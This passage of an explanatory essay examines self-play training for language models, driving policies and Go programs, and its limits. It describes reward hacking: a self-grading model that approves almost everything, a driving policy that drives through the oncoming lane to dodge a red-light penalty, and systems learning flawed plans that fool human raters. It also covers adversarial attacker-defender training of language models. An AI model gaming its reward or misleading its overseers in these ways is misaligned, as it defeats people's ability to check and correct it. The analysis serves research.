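δ is the drop in average log probability per token, where a *token* is a word or part of a word. A fall from −0.5 to −1.2 gives a δ of 0.7. The model then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. Its scores rose by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and 5.21 points on a mathematics competition. A misleading hint can shift the probabilities as much as a helpful one, and G-Zero's theoretical guarantee assumes that few of the preferred answers are worse.

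Using the same model as solver and grader is riskier still, because the model can raise its reward by grading more generously as well as by writing better answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a failure in which the grader approves almost everything.

### When the tasks only look varied

R-Zero penalises the proposer when many questions in a batch share the same wording. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. But questions can differ in wording and still require the same steps, which *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the *diversity illusion*. For example, a question about trains and one about water tanks may both be solved with the same equation.

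Wei and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions grew longer while mathematics scores stopped improving. In one example, the proposer added story text but no new condition. A developer who measured length or wording would conclude that the questions were becoming more varied and difficult, although the density of most kinds of reasoning had not changed.

Self-play may never generate some kinds of tasks. The simplest version in *PhysEvolve* based its tasks on single recordings of physical events. In 100 rounds, it produced no questions about what would happen if someone intervened, or about what would have happened under other conditions. It could not reach these questions because a single recording does not contain the answers to them.

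### When weak checks cause collapse

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated filtering the tasks that enter training from rewarding the answers, two jobs that a grader often does together. Their training loop was much like the one Absolute Zero uses for deduction tasks. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement among its own 16 answers.

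They repeated the experiment in a toy programming language in which every program gives one definite whole number. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Filter | Reward for the solver | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | Under 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Under 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

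With the filter on, even the reward based on agreement among the solver's answers worked. With it off, the solver learned from that reward to give the same answer every time, and the agreement score approached 1 while accuracy approached 0. Ambiguous tasks did the most damage because the solver's answers could agree on them most easily, so bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones.

The reward based on true outputs failed in Python for another reason. The proposer filled the training data with programs whose results depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, so they had no stable answer to learn. This could not happen in the toy language, and accuracy there stayed near its starting level.

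*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, says that training normally collapses when either the filter or the reward fails. In the experiments, however, the filter was enough to keep training stable with every reward tested. The experiments covered only output prediction, where running the program twice removes most bad tasks. No filter that needs so little computation exists for essays or business plans.

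Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected tasks through. When they admitted 5 percent, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy held up. When they admitted 40 percent, accuracy on the practised type of task collapsed. The average over several types of test stayed nearly normal, so a developer who watched only that average would have noticed the collapse very late.

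### Model collapse

A related problem, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call *model collapse*, arises when a model trains on text from earlier models without any grader. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they found that rare features disappear first and that later models produce increasingly narrow output.

The simplest case is a model that only learns how often each thing occurs. If something makes up one in a thousand examples, and each model trains on a thousand examples generated by the previous one, the chance that it is missing from the first set is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Once it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. Neural networks generalise, so they can still give some probability to things missing from their training data, but that probability falls over generations until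 the models practically never produce them.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on discarding the old data. In their analysis of linear regression, replacing all the data in each generation makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each new batch is added to the earlier data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its effect on the squared error is proportional to 1/n². The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. They also found that keeping the real data prevented collapse in language models.

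The reply counters the claim that training on synthetic data must ruin a model, but it does not explain how a model could improve, since real data mixed in this way only preserves what the first generation learned. Self-play improves a model because each game or program adds information from outside the network. AlphaZero discarded old games and used no human data, and it did not collapse, because the rules determined the result of every new game.

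### New abilities or better use of old ones

Critics argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model reliably give answers it could already give occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training that used automatic graders. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed hundreds.

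If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | p = 0.30 | p = 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | p = 0.90 | p = 0 | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score but left it unable to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues studied models that practised on human-written problems, so their result concerns the training method, not self-generated tasks in particular. The concern applies more strongly to R-Zero, because its labels are always answers the solver already gives 30 to 70 percent of the time.

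Transfer between subjects also fits this view. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on explanations made from the searches of self-play board-game programs. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The board-game records contained no mathematics lessons, so the model probably learned to make better use of mathematics from its earlier training.

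By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a language model for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model could solve some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. Longer training may therefore do more than sharpen abilities the model already has, and short experiments could miss this effect.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as already having an ability. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including proofs that nobody has found. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct proof, the model needs about 700 million attempts for an even chance of producing one, and a grader must be able to recognise it.

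AlphaZero shows that it means little for an answer to be possible in principle. With about 250 legal moves at each turn, its untrained network would produce any particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10²⁴⁰ attempts. Every brilliant game was possible before training, but so unlikely that it would be strange to say AlphaZero merely sharpened an ability it already had. It learned to play such games through small improvements that built on one another over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

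R-Zero peaked in its third round and J-Zero was still improving in its tenth, but both runs of improvement were far shorter than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero also had a search that reliably found better moves than its network did alone. A solver without such a search can learn only from its own successful attempts, so a task it never solves gives it no positive example. An easier version of that task may provide the missing step, which is why AlphaProof's self-generated variations were valuable.

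### Mathematics that no human had

Language models have now produced results that were in nobody's training data. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They translated the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

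The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in very high dimensions. This disproof also passed Lean's checks. A familiar style or confident tone cannot affect the outcome of such checks, so the results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

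These proofs show that language models can go beyond existing human knowledge, but not how much self-generated practice contributed. OpenAI has said since its first reasoning model in 2024 that it trains such models with large-scale reinforcement learning, but has not published what share of the training tasks the models generated. The models also searched at length for these proofs, and outsiders cannot compare them with the same models before reinforcement learning. AlphaProof remains the better evidence about training, because DeepMind has described where its problems came from and how it learned from them.

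### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train language models to resist misuse. The proposer becomes an attacker that writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and the solver becomes a defender that should refuse them while still helping with harmless requests. This setup resembles Go more than proposer–solver training does, because each side succeeds mostly when the other fails.

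In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Mickel Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender while another model graded the exchanges. The attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender also resisted attacks better than one trained against a fixed attacker. Liu and colleagues show that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of this game would respond safely to any request, but training may stop far from an equilibrium, as it did in Go.

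Later, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Anselm Paulus and colleagues (2025) trained separate attacker and defender models, using a judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring each one alone. The defender became more helpful and harder to attack. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) saved successful attacks and reused them in training so that the defender would not forget how to handle them.

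The grader in each case is a model, so an attack that also misleads the grader will not be penalized and may never enter the training data as a failure. A model that resists known attacks may also still fail against new ones, as KataGo did.

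## What the record implies for superhuman systems in the real world

Driving provides some of the best evidence on self-play for physical tasks. Traffic resembles a game because each driver's best action depends on what the others do. But drivers share an interest in avoiding collisions, so traffic isn't zero-sum, and no set of rules determines exactly who has driven well.

### Learning to drive in simulation

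In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One neural network controls them all. Training rewards it for reaching a series of destinations and keeping to its lane, and penalizes it for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs.

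If all the drivers behaved alike, the network would learn to deal with only one kind, so the researchers gave each road user its own random weights for the rewards and penalties. Some drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with unpredictable behaviour. KataGo's training had much less of this variety, because the same network judged positions for both sides.

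Gigaflow also addresses the low density of useful training data. Most driving is uneventful, and the network soon predicts its outcome too well to learn much more from it. Gigaflow therefore skips up to 80 percent of the samples and concentrates training on moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the full run. Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and the policy reliably got every vehicle through only after about a trillion training steps.

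The policy beat the best specialised programs on three independent benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax, which uses scenes recorded on real roads, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them. In 78 cases the vehicle was already in a collision when the scenario began, and in 104 the other simulated vehicles made the crash unavoidable. They blamed their policy for the other five, or about one in 8,800 scenarios. They were judging their own program, but they released videos of the failures.

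These tests were less realistic than their use of recorded scenes suggests. In nuPlan and Waymax, variants of a standard car-following formula controlled the other vehicles, so the policy never had to deal with a human driver reacting to it.

In a longer simulation, the policy drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But every road user in the simulation was a copy of the same network, and the researchers made them all prioritise safety, reduced the random variation in how vehicles moved and let the network update its controls more often. The result is good evidence that these copies can drive safely together, but weak evidence about how they would drive among people.

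### What the simulator leaves out

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test the policy on a real road, and they say that claims about the physical world would require more work. Their network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, whereas a real car must estimate them from its sensors. Gigaflow adds noise and hides some objects, but *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors could supply the information that such policies use. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) makes progress on this by training driving policies through self-play on simulated images.

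Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as their policy improved, very rare simulator bugs came to account for most of the remaining failures. Many vehicles recorded as leaving the road had only touched a gap in the digital map, sometimes less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly watched recordings of failures, fixed the bugs and retrained the policy. This process makes the simulator more consistent, but only comparison with real roads can show whether it is accurate.

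Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for Tartu, Estonia. They used a detailed map of the city's streets, and their neural networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

Early versions made no real progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues fixed this by varying the strength of each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10 percent during training, without giving the network these values. So an inexact simulator can still prepare a system for a different environment if training covers a range of possible errors. But the researchers had to know to vary the steering, just as KataGo's developers had to know about looping groups before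 they could add them to its training.

The grader caused a different problem. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalises vehicles for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalises vehicles that have crossed the line but are not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its penalty was very similar, so the exploit is not inevitable.

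The software calculated the penalty correctly every time, but the penalty was based on crossing a line, which does not fully describe running a red light. Go avoids this problem because the rules for calculating the score also define winning. In driving, even the benchmarks differ on how to score a violation. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it at all.

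### Drivers that cooperate only with their own kind

Sisask and colleagues also created 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Their policy controlled both cars and avoided every collision. However, the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases, although only the side road had a give-way line. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in just one case, so the policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning which car has priority.

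A simple game shows why more self-play may not fix this. Two drivers approach each other, and each keeps left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Self-play can settle on either, but a driver that learned to keep left will crash in a country where people keep right.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is just as safe against an opponent using a strategy from another. A Go program can therefore ignore human conventions, but a self-driving car has to follow them. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play training.

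Self-play has already worked with physical machines in drone racing, where drones trained in a league of varied opponents outperformed a champion-level human pilot at speeds above 22 metres per second. Racing is a narrower task than city driving because it has a clear winner and far fewer kinds of situation. Companies are also starting to apply self-play to traffic. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using it to train autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous moments on the road.

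### A safe average on real roads

Waymo's driverless taxis have a long record on public roads, and it shows how a system can do well on average but still have trouble in particular situations. The record is not evidence for or against self-play as a training method.

Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

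Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. As a fraction of the local human rate, Waymo's crash rate was therefore about 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

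On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and changes by Waymo, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

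These mistakes caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to the injury figures. Even mistakes that do cause crashes can have little effect on an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car comes to a closed road once every 100,000 miles, wrongly enters one in ten, and crashes on one in twenty of those entries. Mishandling a tenth of all closures would then add only 0.05 crashes per million miles, or about 4 percent of the 1.28 in the study, which would be hard to notice from the crash rate alone.

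Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Remote staff can also help the cars when they have problems, so the record measures the whole service rather than the driving software alone. The average therefore needs careful interpretation, but it is still strong evidence that the service has prevented injuries.

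### From games to deployment

The evidence from games supports the following argument about systems in the real world:

1. Self-play took programs beyond human experience and made them superhuman.
2. These programs trained with an exact simulator and an exact grader.
3. They still had serious weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.
4. Systems in the real world usually lack an exact simulator, an exact grader or both.
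5. Therefore, a wide range of self-generated experience does not by itself show how a system will behave in the real world.

Such systems may still work, and road trials, independent tests or a limited range of uses could give good reasons to trust them.

Good evidence supports the claim that self-play went beyond human experience, although Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins suggest that the lead over the best humans is limited. But a program that finds new strategies doesn't necessarily cover every situation. It can discover a corner sequence that no human knew and still misjudge a ring of stones that a novice could save.

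KataGo trained with an exact simulator and exact scoring, so errors in them cannot explain its weaknesses. However, the rules determine a score only for finished games, and KataGo learned to evaluate unfinished games from self-play, where both sides had the same blind spots.

Cepheus, a limit poker program that learned from its own play, is almost impossible to exploit because its algorithm considered every decision in the game. Weaknesses remain in programs that learn from only a sample of situations, such as KataGo, because their games are too large to examine completely. Driving and laboratory work also involve too many situations to examine completely, so systems for them are more like KataGo than Cepheus in this respect.

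Some uses of AI have an exact grader. If a proof checker examines every proof a system produces, an unfamiliar problem may waste computation, but it won't lead anyone to rely on a false proof of the formal statement. The check makes up for gaps in the training data. Self-driving cars have no equivalent, because nobody can check how real traffic will respond to a maneuver before the car makes it.

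The last step assumes that inexact conditions cannot be relied on to remove gaps that remained under exact ones. This could be too pessimistic about tasks that are more forgiving than Go. A Go program has to act on every turn, and one misjudged group can decide the game, whereas a car can often slow down and a laboratory robot can repeat an experiment. But these advantages come from the task and the safeguards around the system, so they are separate evidence of safety. They also have limits, since stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than continuing.

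### The case for learning from the world itself

Silver and Sutton accept that earlier game-playing agents did not cross the gap from simulation to reality. They propose that agents learn continually from their own actions in the real world. Such an agent needs no simulator to predict the consequences of its actions, because it can observe them.

Continual learning also addresses part of the weakness found in Go. KataGo's network stayed frozen while the adversary played about a million training games, whereas a continually learning agent could change after its first few losses. Silver and Sutton describe an agent that learns to work around broken hardware and another that adapts when a pandemic changes society. A continually learning agent could also notice that its behaviour distresses people and stop. A fixed system may keep applying what it learned after conditions have changed.

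Training only on human data would also have the coverage problem, since human records contain little about situations that only a superhuman system would create. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have explained a physical problem in Newtonian terms. Moving beyond Newtonian mechanics required experiments whose results could contradict the experts.

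Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing an extreme form of this idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a planned "superlearner" that would learn everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Kahn reports that three of the company's recent hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, whose league trained some agents solely to find weaknesses in others. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also led the study that compared games to spinning tops, so the company has people who know exploitability well.

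Sutton's optimism rests on continued learning rather than better simulators. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab together. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". On this view, even a large amount of simulated experience could never be enough, which agrees with the conclusion of the argument above. The disagreement is over whether continued learning would make up for the shortfall.

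One difficulty is that real-world experience accumulates slowly. Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) without a driver, a distance Gigaflow can simulate in roughly 60 hours. If a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times. A simulator could produce it thousands of times a day, but only if its rules allow the situation to occur and represent it accurately.

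An agent that learns continually also has to survive its mistakes, or at least avoid harming others while it makes them. A Go program can lose games harmlessly as it learns, but an agent running a chemical plant has to learn to prevent explosions without causing any. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that agents may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. They also see a benefit in the time that physical experience takes, such as trials of a new drug, because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

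### The cautious case and its critics

Wang, Tseng and their colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from Go, where a program that was superhuman on average was still not robust. Adam Gleave, who worked on both the attacks and the defences, had earlier found similar failures in simulated robots. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the rules are exact, KataGo was far stronger than people, and KataGo's developers knew the attack they were defending against. If a defence is hard to build there, developers of systems with more at stake should not assume that a more capable system will be robust.

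An important limit on this evidence is that most systems will never face an opponent trained to defeat them. People used KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic attack, and a weather forecasting system has no opponent at all. For systems that don't face such an opponent, how often difficult situations arise in ordinary use matters more than the worst case.

But situations can change without anyone intending harm, as when workers close part of a freeway. A system can also find weak points through its own training. The policy in the Tartu simulator learned to use the oncoming lane because a gap in the penalty let it collect more reward that way, though nobody was trying to trick it. Systems that detect fraud, trade in markets or protect computer networks do have opponents. An attack may also spread after one person finds it, as happened when people learned to beat KataGo from the adversary's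 games.

A second objection is that known attacks are easy to defend against. In the nine-round experiment on KataGo, the defender used far less computation than the attackers and quickly learned to beat each one. A software company can also send a correction to every vehicle, while human drivers must each learn from experience. This is an advantage when failures are minor and the company finds out about them quickly.

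It is hard to know whether a correction covers the whole problem or only the known examples. KataGo kept losing to new versions of the same attack after defenses were added. Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after the changes that followed the May incidents. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases a repair that worked on earlier examples would not have been enough to show that the problem was gone. The harm from the first failure matters too, because even an easy repair afterwards doesn't undo an accident.

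Large general models might also avoid the narrow mistakes of Go networks. David Wu observed that people usually understand the two-headed dragon soon after someone explains it. A language model trains on explanations of many subjects and can use a new one while it works, but KataGo's network can learn only from positions and results. Broad knowledge could help a model detect when a familiar rule does not apply.

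But automated search can find weaknesses in general models too. Samvelyan also describes Rainbow Teaming, a method that evolves a varied set of prompts to draw undesirable answers from language models, and reports that it was used to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Broad training had therefore not removed every weakness, though this does not show whether general models have more or fewer weaknesses than Go networks.

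A high average score can also hide whether a model fails intermittently or always fails on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly. If every attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of error, the model will get a question right five times in a row about 86 percent of the time. If it fails the same 3 percent of questions every time, it will be right on all five attempts at the other 97 percent. Repeating a question or taking a vote can help with intermittent errors but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, as KataGo did with many rings.

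The remaining objection is that humans have weaknesses too. Drivers get tired, investors fall for frauds, and optical illusions fool almost everyone. If an automated car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until it is perfect will cause avoidable injuries. The comparison with KataGo may also make humans look more robust than they are, since nobody can freeze a professional player's memory and practise against that person a million times.

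However, copies of a program can all fail in the same way. If each of 1,000 human drivers has an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a junction, about 10 will misjudge it. If 1,000 cars run identical software that has a 1 percent chance of containing the same error, the expected number of failures is also 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that none will fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will. Society also has long experience with human weaknesses and uses licences, audits and second opinions to guard against them. A superhuman system may need different safeguards because it can make mistakes where people do not expect them.

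### Gaps in competence and changes of goal

All the Go programs' failures so far have been failures of competence. KataGo misjudged the position but still chose moves that, by its own evaluation, would help it win. More search gave it better information about the consequences of its moves, and when it could still save its ring, this often led it to a winning move, as one would expect if its aim had not changed.

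KataGo's aim is also unusually clear, because its developers wrote the search that selects moves with good predicted results. When the network misjudges a ring, correcting its estimate would be enough to correct the play, without giving the program a new objective. This is true even if one describes KataGo as pursuing a high estimate rather than a win, which are different goals when the estimate is wrong.

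In a *goal* failure, by contrast, the system would understand the situation and act skilfully, but towards something its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters, but its behaviour fitted the aim of reaching the end of the level better than the aim of getting the coin.

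The reward was correct throughout this experiment, but training could not separate the two aims because they led to the same actions. The same problem arises whenever two objectives favour the same action in every situation that occurs in training. A system can then earn the same training reward whichever objective it has learned, and more data of the same kind will not show which one it will follow elsewhere.

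The Go results support one part of this reasoning, that even a huge amount of self-generated data can leave a program's behaviour poorly determined in rare situations. They do not show that a new aim will appear in those situations, or how likely that is, so a program's misjudgement of a ring of stones is not evidence that a superhuman system will turn against its developers. A long record of winning also does not show what a less transparent system would pursue outside its training, because several aims may fit the same record equally well.

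The red-light exploit in Tartu differs from the coin example because the written penalty was also wrong during training. The policy did what earned the most reward, but the researchers had failed to express what they wanted. Dharna and colleagues collected many cases of this kind, including a video game agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations so that it would appear to have succeeded. They argue that the same search for reward produces both useful discoveries and unwanted exploits. Limiting a system's freedom to find unexpected solutions may therefore reduce both.

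### When people have to judge the result

Gaps in competence are easier to detect when something outside the system measures success. KataGo evaluated its ring of stones as certain to be safe, but the adversary captured it. The rules of Go made the result a loss, whether or not anyone understood the position.

Judging a system's aims is harder if the grader is a person who cannot fully understand its work. Suppose a system can propose sound plans or flawed plans that look impressive. All the numbers are invented. A rater approves sound plans 90 percent of the time. The rater approves a flawed plan 95 percent of the time after missing the flaw, and 20 percent of the time after noticing it. If the rater notices a share d of the flaws, the approval rate for flawed plans is

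0.95 · (1 − d) + 0.20 · d = 0.95 − 0.75d

The approval rate for flawed plans is higher than 90 percent whenever d, the share of flaws the rater notices, is below about 0.067. If the rater notices half of the flaws, the rate falls to 57.5 percent, so training favours sound plans. If the rater notices only one flaw in 20, the rate is about 91 percent, and training favours flawed plans that look good over sound ones. As a system's abilities move further beyond the rater's, d is likely to fall. Generating more plans for the same rater would then further train the system to produce flawed plans that look good.

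Silver and Sutton argue that human raters who judge an action before seeing its consequences may reject a better strategy because it looks strange. Many Go players might have rejected move 37 for this reason. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens in the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

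Grounded rewards let a system discover strategies that experts would have undervalued, and they can expose plans that only looked good. But someone still has to choose what to measure. For example, the Tartu policy avoided the measurable event of crossing a painted line without obeying the light. Similarly, a person's heart rate and sleep can improve while other parts of their health get worse.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust how the reward combines such measurements, so that people can correct a bad objective before it causes serious harm. They say this would not guarantee perfect alignment. This approach works best when people can recognise the harm and change the objective in time. If the harm takes years to appear, or the system can influence the reports people rely on, users may keep approving the behaviour their feedback was supposed to correct.
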